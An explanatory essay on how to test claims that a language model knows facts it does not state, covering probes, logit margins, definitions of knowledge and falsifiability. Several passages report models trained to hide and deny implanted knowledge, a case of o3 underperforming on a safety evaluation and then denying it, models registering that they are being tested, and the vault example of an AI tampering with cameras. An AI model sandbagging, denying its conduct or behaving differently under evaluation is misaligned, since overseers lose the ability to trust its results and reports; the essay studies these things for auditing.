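# How to test the claim that an AI model knows something it never says

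## What it means to say a model knows something it never says

Latent knowledge, which some papers call hidden knowledge, is knowledge that researchers attribute to an AI model although its ordinary answers do not state it. These models are mostly large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A claim of latent knowledge usually starts from a case where a model answers a question wrongly, or denies having some information, while its internal computations or other behaviour suggest that it has the right answer or the information.

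*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an unusually clean case. A small language model was given 1,200 logic problems, each a list of premises with a candidate conclusion, and asked to answer YES or NO on whether the conclusion follows. Half the conclusions did follow, and each of the others failed to follow because of a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50 percent. A simple classifier using only numbers inside the model sorted the same conclusions with about 90 percent accuracy. Whether the model "knew" the right answers depends a good deal on where one looks and what one counts as saying.

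### From text to answer

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in essence as:

new list = old list + attention update + feed-forward update

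The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward update works on each token separately. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or an activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then samples a token from those probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, and repeats the process with the new token added to the text. Because tokens are sampled, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Researchers who want a repeatable answer use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token.

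For a yes-or-no question, the main quantity of interest is the logit margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. If YES has a logit of 12 and NO has a logit of 9, the margin is 3, so YES is about twenty times as probable as NO and greedy decoding prints YES. Greedy decoding also prints YES at a margin of 0.1, so the printed answer doesn't show how large the margin was.

An observer can therefore look at the hidden states, the logits or the text, each of which contains less information than the one before. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in models that take images as well as text. The researchers asked each model for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was in an image, then tried to recover other facts about the image from the hidden states and the logits. From the hidden states they could recover nearly all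 of these facts, including the colours of objects in the background. From the two logits for "Yes" and "No" they could recover mainly facts that bear on the answer, such as whether noise had corrupted the image. Using more logits let them recover more, including the material and size of a sphere when the question had mentioned only its colour. Reading hidden states requires full access to the model, whereas many commercial services show customers the top twenty logits, and every user sees the text.

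### Probes, AUC, interventions and elicitation

A probe is a small, separate classifier or other simple predictor that researchers train to recover a fact from a model's hidden states. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that language models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Yet on restricted synthetic inputs, a single linear formula applied to the hidden states of several smaller models recovered the sizes of such numbers to within about 2.3 percent. Information is decodable if a stated kind of probe can recover it. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a probe measures only whether information is available, and that the model may not use it.

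The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the logic experiment, the probe reached 0.96. The model's own logit margin reached 0.89, even though the model only ever answered YES, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Valid conclusions mostly got larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was on the YES side of zero. An AUC also needs a baseline, a simpler predictor that the probe must beat before its success is evidence about the model's internals. Here, a baseline that used only word overlap reached 0.76.

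An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to see how the output changes. For example, in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being under evaluation.

Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to state or show what it knows, through prompts or further training. One simple method is to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue.

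### Three situations behind one phrase

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though its internal state contains the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model's probability of writing "BMW" was 0.76, against 0.01 for "Volvo" and practically zero for "Volvo Buses". A probe trained on other questions ranked both correct answers above all four wrong candidates. The researchers score such cases by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and counting the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, a measure closely related to AUC. The model's probabilities of writing each answer ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ordered all eight correctly. They define knowledge as hidden when some score computed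 from the model's internal state orders answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities.

The same pattern appears in economic data. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper by Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), a plain linear regression on models' hidden states estimated figures such as county unemployment and company assets more accurately than the models' written answers did. This does not imply that the models are concealing anything. It may even overstate what they know, because the regression learned from examples with known answers, and some of its accuracy may come from that training. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) at least gives a reason to distinguish knowing from stating. It trained one probe to detect whether a mathematical problem is solvable and another to detect whether the model says it is. Both probes performed well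 above chance, and they picked out distinct patterns in the hidden states.

A model may also act on a fact and deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this, including one that gives advice suited to a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Researchers call a model with a known, deliberately implanted trait a model organism, and use it to check whether detection methods give the right answer. The paper also cites a less artificial case, in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied having done so. Such behaviour is evidence that the model uses the information, and the probe on the Volvo question cannot provide that evidence. The behaviour does not settle how to interpret the denial, since the model in the gender example denies its knowledge because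 it was trained to.

Facts that no human can check are harder still. The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from a report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In the report's example, a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences, scores each by how good its predicted footage would look to people, and carries out the one with the best score.

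Now suppose that one sequence lets a thief steal the diamond but tampers with the camera, so that people watching the footage still see the diamond on its pedestal. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor had to take the tampering into account, so it seems natural to say that the predictor knows about the theft.

Christiano and colleagues want to ask the predictor directly whether the diamond is still there. But people can grade its answers only in situations they understand, and in those situations an honest reporter gets the same grades as one that reproduces what a human evaluator would believe. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center identified the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The 2021 report does not formally define "knowledge". It relies on cases clear enough that nobody would dispute the word, and it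 lists informal signs of knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the computation tracks the fact in question, and that this helps the model do its task better.

In this problem, "latent" means latent for whoever is asking, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for everyone until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, when it became observable for him. An AI system might likewise have an instrument that its users lack, or it might only be better at interpreting the same data. For example, a drone can stream its laser distance readings to an operator who receives every data point but cannot interpret them, while the drone infers the shapes of the objects around it.

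This changes what a test can show. Anyone can look up who makes the Volvo B58, and researchers know a model organism's secret because they put it there. In the vault case, nobody knows the right answer to check the result against, and a probe trained on situations that people understand may fail precisely where they lack that understanding.

### How strong a "never"

Often "never says" means only that the model does not state the fact by default, which is how Cywiński and colleagues define their problem. This claim is modest and also fragile, because a different prompt can change what the model says. The model in the logic experiment answered YES all 1,200 times, but its accuracy rose from 50 to 82 percent when Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples into the prompt.

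A stronger meaning is that the fact never appears across many samples. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question from three models, on about 1,700 questions. On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the candidates by hand, and on 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. For a given prompt and sampling settings, a thousand misses put the probability of a correct answer below about 0.3 percent per attempt, with 95 percent confidence, but they don't prove it is zero.

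The strongest meaning is that the model does not state the fact under any prompt tried, so the result depends on which prompts the researchers chose. The models of Cywiński and colleagues kept their secrets when asked directly, as they were trained to, but often revealed them when the researchers wrote the opening words of the reply. The method of training also matters. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, some of which were also trained not to confess. It reports that models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. A claim that a model stays silent under every prompt is therefore only as strong as the set of prompts tried, and is close to worthless if they are not listed.

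### What hangs on the claim

Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors who examine a model before its release generally see only its inputs and outputs. Their audit will miss a dangerous fact that can be decoded from hidden states but leaves no trace in the output. If the logits carry the fact, or a well-chosen prompt brings it out, the auditors may not need deeper access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on measuring unverbalized evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model registers that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Such a model might behave well because of the test, so its good results would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

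Asking the model is not enough. The basic reason, according to EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is that language models first learn to continue human text, and because people often say false things, the most likely continuation is not necessarily the true one.

When people rely on a model's answers, it matters whether a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact or has it but gave another answer. If the model has the fact, it may only need a better way of choosing what to print. When Gekhman and colleagues let their probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 percent under greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. The gain is small, but repeated sampling alone would not have produced it, since taking the most frequent answer gave 22.0 percent.

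### The order of examination

Anyone examining a claim of latent knowledge should first specify the model, the fact, the prompts, what "never" means, and what result would count against the claim. They should then consider rival explanations. The wording of the questions may have given the answers away, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from its training examples.

Reading the outputs comes before probing because it takes little effort and can change how a probe's result is interpreted. In the logic experiment, someone who started with the probe would have found an AUC of 0.96 alongside chance-level behaviour, and might well have concluded that the model was hiding its verdict. But the model's own logit margin, at 0.89, already contained most of that verdict. Probing then shows how much more the hidden states contain, and an intervention tests whether the model uses it. Elicitation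 tries to get the model to state the answer, though a leading prompt may suggest that answer or merely draw out a guess.

The last step is to weigh the results by each method's error rates, which researchers need models with known secrets to measure. Suppose a detection method flags 80 percent of the models that hide something and 20 percent of those that do not. If one model in ten hides something, then among a hundred models the method flags eight that do and eighteen that do not, so less than a third of the flagged models are hiding something.

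## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

People who disagree about whether a model knows something may only be using the word "know" differently. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applied five standard philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed philosophers and computer scientists. The respondents' disagreements seemed to come from slightly different definitions. Four definitions are precise enough to test. Each rules out different results, so a researcher has to choose one before running the experiment.

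### A stated kind of probe can recover the fact

On the least demanding definition, a model knows a fact if the fact can be decoded from its hidden states. This definition rules out almost nothing unless it limits the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that, under mild conditions, hidden states therefore contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. In the logic experiment, the premises and the candidate conclusion already settle whether the conclusion follows, so by this measure the hidden states would contain the verdict even if the model had computed nothing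 useful.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on what the reader can compute. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore start by fixing a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The V-information from X to Y is the improvement that seeing X makes to the best prediction of Y within that family:

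I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty any predictor in V can achieve when given X, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the true value of Y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors are not given X.

Suppose half the conclusions in a set are valid. Without the hidden state, the best prediction is 50 percent every time, which gives a penalty of 1 bit per conclusion. Now suppose the best linear classifier on the hidden state assigns a probability of 90 percent to either "valid" or "invalid" for each conclusion, and that this verdict is right nine times in ten. Its average penalty is 0.47 bits, so the hidden state holds 0.53 bits of usable information about validity for a linear classifier.

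Computation can create usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. In the logic experiment, for instance, linear probes reached an AUC of at most 0.60 on the first few layers and about 0.95 by layer 16, even though the later layers were computed from the same input. Researchers can also estimate V-information from a limited number of examples, with known error bounds, if the family is simple enough.

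Villuri and colleagues build their definitions on this idea. They say a model knows a verdict at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict the verdict from that layer's hidden state, and expresses the verdict to the degree that the printed answer predicts it. If linear probes did no better than chance, that would contradict a claim that the model knows the verdict in this sense. But the claim can be true even if the model never uses the information, or if the same information is available from something much simpler, such as the words of the question. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses the second possibility by measuring only the usable information that a hidden state adds to a chosen baseline.

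### The model ranks right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, which is any function that uses the model to give each candidate answer a number. For a question q and a score S, the share of pairs in the right order, as counted in the Volvo example, is

K_q(S) = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Here Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise.

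The question "What is the capital of Australia?" might have two right answers ("Canberra" and "the city of Canberra") and three wrong ones ("Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth"), which make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Suppose the scores are 0.50 for "Canberra", 0.30 for "Sydney", 0.20 for "the city of Canberra", 0.10 for "Melbourne" and 0.05 for "Perth". "Canberra" scores higher than all three wrong answers, while "the city of Canberra" scores higher than two of them but below "Sydney". Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K_q is 5/6, or 0.83. A random order would average 0.5. If "Sydney" had the highest score instead, two pairs would be in the wrong order and K_q could be at most 4/6, or 0.67, so a model can give a wrong answer the highest score and still do better than chance on this measure.

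The full definition averages K_q over different wordings of the question. A stricter version, K\*, equals 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording, and 0 otherwise. Comparing answers to the same question matters because a probe that judges single statements might only be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model may have good reason to reject "Sydney" without knowing that the answer is Canberra. The definition leaves out related facts, such as whether the model also places Canberra in Australia, and Gekhman and colleagues list this as a limitation.

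Written with K and averaged over a set of facts, their condition for hidden knowledge is that one internal score, which may use hidden states, beats every external score, which may use only output probabilities, by a margin Δ:

average K(internal) > highest average K(any external) + Δ

The margin Δ is there to exclude insignificant differences, and the researchers set it with a paired t-test at the 5 percent level.

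The word "any" makes this condition demanding. In the Volvo example, the researchers also asked the model whether each candidate was correct and used its probability of replying "True" as a score. That external score ordered five of the eight pairs correctly, so the probe, which ordered all eight correctly, leads by three pairs rather than five.

### Something inside the model works like a belief

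Philosophers usually require more of a belief than that an observer can detect it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. An earlier probe for truth looked accurate until Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy on a set of common facts then fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Accuracy alone is a weak test because, on well-settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. A probe may be detecting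 one of those properties instead of truth.

Coherence requires the beliefs to be consistent with each other and to survive rewording. A representation fails if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) calculated how far they would have to move their probe's probabilities to make them consistent. The median adjustment was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. But a model can easily be coherent without knowing anything. In *JevBench* (2026), a test of whether models' probabilities fit together, a reference model that ignores its input scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence but is no more accurate than chance.

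Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. If the direction in the hidden states that separates true from false differs between subjects, a probe trained on statements about cities may be useless for medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that the direction differs even within one subject, between positive and negated statements about cities.

The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model relied on that representation, its advice should get worse. If it still recommends the umbrella as before, the representation fails the standard.

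A claim that meets all four standards is much stronger than a claim that the information can be decoded. But the standards come in degrees, so the researcher has to say how much of each is enough. Otherwise, nearly any set of results could be called "belief-like".

### The model acts as if the fact were true

A fourth definition is based only on behaviour: a model knows a fact if it is disposed to act in ways that would suit the fact if it were true. The model organism that gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender is a plausible example.

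An action alone doesn't show what someone believes, because actions also depend on aims. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may expect dry weather or may not mind getting wet. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), many philosophers who define belief by dispositions accept that they can't specify the dispositions for belief without also specifying those for desire. Wilder, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in a blog post that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. So some standard of rational behaviour has to limit which beliefs one may attribute.

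Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts about the same unknown fact, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, from its replies to some of these prompts, then used z to predict its other replies.

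A single number could in principle encode any behaviour if the rule for turning it into replies were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only simple rules. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β are constants for that prompt. The chance of acting must then rise or fall steadily with the degree of belief. Under this restriction, z put held-out replies in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The weaker models show that an attribution of belief can fail this test.

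A model's beliefs can be wrong, so a claim that it knows something also needs evidence that its behaviour follows the facts. Behavioural evidence also covers only the situations that researchers have tried. Friedl and colleagues prove that training on feedback about behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. As in the vault case, a system that simulates its evaluators could appear honest throughout training. A behavioural test limited to the same situations would not distinguish it from an honest system either.

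### Why searching cannot settle the matter

A claim of latent knowledge often rests on two statements, that some decoder finds the fact inside the model and that no external score does as well. The philosopher Karl Popper drew attention to the logic of such statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no finite search can refute "unicorns exist", because failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. A single black swan, however, refutes "all swans are white", though no number of white swans can prove it.

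"Some decoder finds X" has the same form as the statement about unicorns. Even after a hundred probes fail, the next one might succeed. The decoder claim is also too easy to confirm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies attempts to match the steps of an algorithm to the internal states of a neural network. It proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the map between them can be as complicated as needed. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. Those maps also worked on unseen data, so testing on held-out examples does not by itself solve the problem.

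The claim "No external score does as well" has the same form as the statement about swans. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, and a fourth might have matched the internal one. They call their result a lower bound on hidden knowledge because a better internal score than their linear probe may exist. That is fair if the best external score is among the three they tried. Otherwise, the measured gap between internal and external scores could be too large.

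Together, the two statements make a claim that no finite set of experiments can prove or refute, so the remedy is to make a narrower claim.

### What to fix in advance

Before looking at the results, the researcher should write down:

- the exact model, including any system prompt or persona, and whether the claim is about the model in that role or about the underlying network
- the fact or set of facts, and where the correct labels come from
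- the prompts, sampling settings and number of samples behind the statement that the model "never says" it
- the class of probe, the hidden states it may read, and how to choose the layer
- the training data, and what must not appear in both training and test sets. Gekhman and colleagues let no subject or object from their training facts appear in the test facts, so that the probe could not learn the answers itself.
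- the baselines, including at least one based on the output probabilities
- the margin by which the probe must win, and how to calculate the uncertainty. A rule can serve instead of a number.
- a case where the method ought to find nothing

The last item is easy to forget. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gives a good example. Its method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from the model's hidden states which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On items the models did not know, it was 0.28 to 0.40. After further training removed the knowledge from a model, recognition fell to the level of a question the model had never known. If recognition had stayed high, it would have been hard to keep calling it a measure of the model's knowledge.

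Once these choices are fixed, "some decoder" becomes "a linear classifier trained in this way", and one experiment can show that this classifier fails. "No external score" becomes "none of these three scores", which one experiment can establish, subject to ordinary statistical error.

A claim that specifies a class of probes and a list of baselines is less general. If a linear probe fails, the fact may still be present in a form that only a more complicated probe can read. An unlisted baseline may also match a probe that beats every listed one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no general rule for choosing the class. It suggests linear maps when there is reason to expect that the model represents the fact linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. A researcher who is unsure can name two or three classes beforehand and report the result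 for each.

### How a claim escapes its test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper complained that Freud and Adler had framed their theories so that evidence could only confirm them, whereas Einstein's theory had implications that would have refuted it if they had turned out false. Claims of latent knowledge can easily become unfalsifiable in the same way, most often when their defenders read each failure as deeper concealment. If a linear probe finds nothing, they say the model must encode the secret non-linearly. If a non-linear probe also fails, they say the secret must be spread over many tokens. They count both the model's denial and its confession as evidence that it is hiding something. Any of these explanations may be true in a given case, but each is a new claim that needs its own test, so it can't save the original claim from a failed one.

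Researchers can also weaken a claim after seeing the results, so that "the model knows the answer" becomes "the answer is partly decodable at one layer" while the paper's title stays the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of the mechanisms inside small language models, argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis for this reason. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. Overstatement seems to be common in the study of models' internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to compare the wording of published claims with the evidence behind them. It judged 47 to 54 percent of the claims too strongly worded, depending on how it treated conventional phrases. It adds that many papers use strong language in the abstract and hedge in the body.

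One way to protect the claim from contrary evidence is to change its subject. If an assistant persona shows no sign of knowing a fact, one can say that the base model beneath the persona knows it. Wilder leaves open which entity holds a belief, which is a good reason to state which one the claim is about before the experiment. One can also change the model's supposed aims, so that a wrong answer counts as deliberate. A researcher who tries forty layers and five kinds of probe, then reports the best combination, is presenting a search as a test.

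### A claim filled in

Suppose a new model answers YES to nearly every problem in the logic task, and a researcher suspects that it knows which conclusions follow. Borrowing most of the design from Villuri and colleagues, the researcher could write:

> For this model and this prompt, a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last input token ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones better than any of four baselines: the YES–NO logit margin, the word overlap between premises and conclusion, a probe on a separate text encoder, and a probe on the same model with the premises removed. The test problems have logical structures that do not occur in the training problems, and the choice of layer uses only the training problems. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in AUC between the regression and the best baseline lies entirely above 0.02.

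The researcher would calculate the interval by resampling whole logical structures, because problems with the same structure resemble each other and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. The threshold of 0.02 is a judgement, but results can fall on either side of it. In the original experiment, the smallest model's probe beat its logit margin by 0.076, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.096, and would pass. The largest model had a gap of 0.008, with an interval that ended at 0.019, and would fail. Because those results were known when the threshold was set, it is a real test only for a new model.

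Several results would defeat the claim, and they would mean different things. If the logit margin ranks the conclusions as well as the probe does, the output probabilities already contain the verdict, so it isn't hidden. Villuri and colleagues point out that moving the cut-off between YES and NO should then correct the answers. If the probe does well but the logit margin stays near 0.5, moving the cut-off should not help. If both stay near 0.5, the linear probe has found no verdict.

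If the probe does just as well without the premises, it has learned to spot implausible sentences, and its score is not evidence about logic. The whole procedure would be suspect if it reported a clear gap on a task the model can't do. Villuri and colleagues checked this with problems about where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. The probe reached an AUC of only 0.58, and the logit margin 0.54.

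Even if the claim survives, it does not show that the model uses the verdict. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for claims about the internal causes of a model's errors to have a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. Here the researcher could predict that shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction for "valid" will raise the logit margin more than an equally large shift in a random direction. If the prediction fails, so does the claim that the model uses the verdict along that direction, even though the verdict can still be decoded.

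## Comparison with unobservable mental states, and the role of parsimony

A claim of latent knowledge explains what a model does, or what a probe finds in it, by something inside the model. Psychologists have argued about explanations of this form for a century. Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, wanted laws that connected stimuli with responses. They distrusted unobservable inner states because a theorist could adjust them to fit any result. Someone who hears that a model "really knows" the answer it got wrong may well suspect the same.

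### Summaries and posits

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, argued that psychologists were confusing two kinds of concept. They used "intervening variable" for a concept that only summarises relations between things people have observed, and "hypothetical construct" for one whose use implies that some unobserved entity or process exists.

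Electrical resistance is like an intervening variable. Saying that a wire has a certain resistance means that a given voltage will produce a given current, so anyone who accepts the measurements has to accept the resistance. An electron, however, is supposed to be a thing, and statements about electrons mean more than the measurements that support them. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this excess "surplus meaning", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

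A hypothetical construct can be false even if every observation agrees with it, because it has surplus meaning. For example, the kinetic theory of gases says that a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics. With a few simplifying assumptions, the theory implies the law PV = K (pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature), but the law does not imply that the particles exist.

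An intervening variable can't fail like this, though it may be inconvenient. The psychologist Clark Hull defined "habit strength" as a product of functions of four measurable quantities, among them the number of rewards and the delay before each one. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that one could group these factors in 15 equivalent ways, each giving a different set of intervening variables. No experiment could favour one grouping over another.

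"Decodable" works much like "resistance". To say that validity is decodable by a kind of linear probe means only that such a probe, trained in a stated way, can sort valid conclusions from invalid ones. "The model knows which conclusions follow" has surplus meaning, because it could be false even if the probe's score were exactly as reported, for instance if the model never uses what the probe reads.

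Both kinds of term are respectable, but writers can easily shift from one to the other without noticing. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of Freud's libido, which is introduced as a general name for sexual needs but a few chapters later flows, backs up behind dams and turns into anxiety. They object that these properties were added without announcement and that the nervous system has no pipes for anything to flow through, not that libido is unobservable. The same shift can easily happen with "hidden knowledge". Gekhman and colleagues define it as a gap between two scores, but the word "hidden" suggests that the model is holding something back.

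MacCorquodale and Meehl ask more of a hypothetical construct than of a summary. It should be true and compatible with what the next more basic science has established. In 1948 that science was neurophysiology, which was still immature. For a language model, the next level down is arithmetic that anyone with full access to the model can inspect. MacCorquodale and Meehl also note that hypothetical constructs "need not be in principle unobservable", so the behaviourists' complaint about unobservables doesn't rule out latent knowledge in the strong sense, even though it is a hypothetical construct.

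### Rules that speakers cannot state

The closest precedent comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that speakers know the rules of their grammar, although most could not state them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, philosophers call such knowledge "tacit" because people can rarely say what they know and because it is largely inaccessible to consciousness.

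Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, doubted that the idea was clear enough to use. He imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. One draws heavily on Latin models, and the other is a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars pick out the same infinite set of English sentences, and the boys from the two schools sound alike. Quine says a rule *fits* someone's speech if it describes that speech truly, but *guides* someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. Each grammar therefore fits the speech of all the boys but guides only the half who were taught it. Neither guides native speakers, who never learned a grammar.

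Chomsky's position falls between fitting and guiding, because he holds that native speakers follow one set of rules rather than another without being able to state either. Quine asks what evidence could show which set they follow. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot decide between the grammars, because both allow the same sentences. Asking speakers directly doesn't help either, because the linguist has no criterion for what makes a division the real one, and so does not understand the question. Someone who asks a model whether it "secretly knew" an answer has the same problem if they haven't first decided what would count as secretly knowing.

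Quine allowed that talk of implicit guidance would make sense if it were connected to some observable disposition other than judging sentences well formed, such as a readiness to accept certain inferences and not others. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky has answered Quine's criticisms, but argues that he has not. Whoever is right, Quine's demand is fair. Someone who attributes one inner organisation to a speaker rather than another should be able to describe something the speaker would do differently.

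### A hundred sentences

Gareth Evans met that demand in 1981 with a toy language, which Wright (1986) works through in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. For example, if *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

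Suppose a language has 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. Two theories give the right meaning for every sentence. The first has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The second has 21: ten for what the names refer to, ten for what the predicates mean, and one for how to combine them. No test of what the sentences mean can separate the two theories.

Evans proposed to read the two theories as claims about causes. On the list theory, a competent speaker has 100 separate inner states, one behind each sentence. On the compositional theory, the speaker has 20, one for each word. Two of these states explain the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each state helps explain the responses to ten sentences.

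The two theories make different predictions about learning. Ten well-chosen sentences can contain all 20 words. Someone with a state for each word, who has worked out from those sentences what every word contributes, should understand the other 90 sentences on first hearing them. Someone with a state for each sentence would have to learn each of the other 90 separately.

They also differ about loss. If the state for *a* fails, the speaker should lose the ten sentences about John together. If the states for *a* and *F* both fail, the speaker should lose 19 sentences, because *Fa* belongs to both groups. With 100 independent states, such a pattern would be extremely unlikely. There are about 17 trillion ways to lose ten sentences out of 100, and only 20 of them remove exactly the sentences that contain one particular word. If every combination were equally likely, the odds against such a loss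 would be roughly 870 billion to one.

According to Heal (1994), tacit knowledge of a theory requires a separate inner element for each of the theory's propositions, and the causal relations between these elements must match the logical relations between the propositions. The evidence is the pattern in what people explicitly believe, and in what they would believe in other circumstances, such as which beliefs they lose together.

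Wright accepts that such data would be highly significant, but asks why they should favour a theory about *meaning*. One could keep the list of 100 axioms and add that a single physical state contributes to every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the losses without assuming that the state has anything to do with John. Wright also notices that Evans needs only 20 states for 21 axioms. A speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly, so the combining axiom has no state of its own. To Wright, this suggests that Evans has not explained what the axioms describe.

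The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Davies. A speaker stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells depend on nutrients, and when a supply fails, all the sentences containing one word are lost together. This makes it look as if the speaker works out sentence meanings from word meanings, although the speaker has stored a list. Anyone who damages part of a neural network and sees a group of related answers fail could be misled in the same way. That part may have supported the answers without carrying the information in them.

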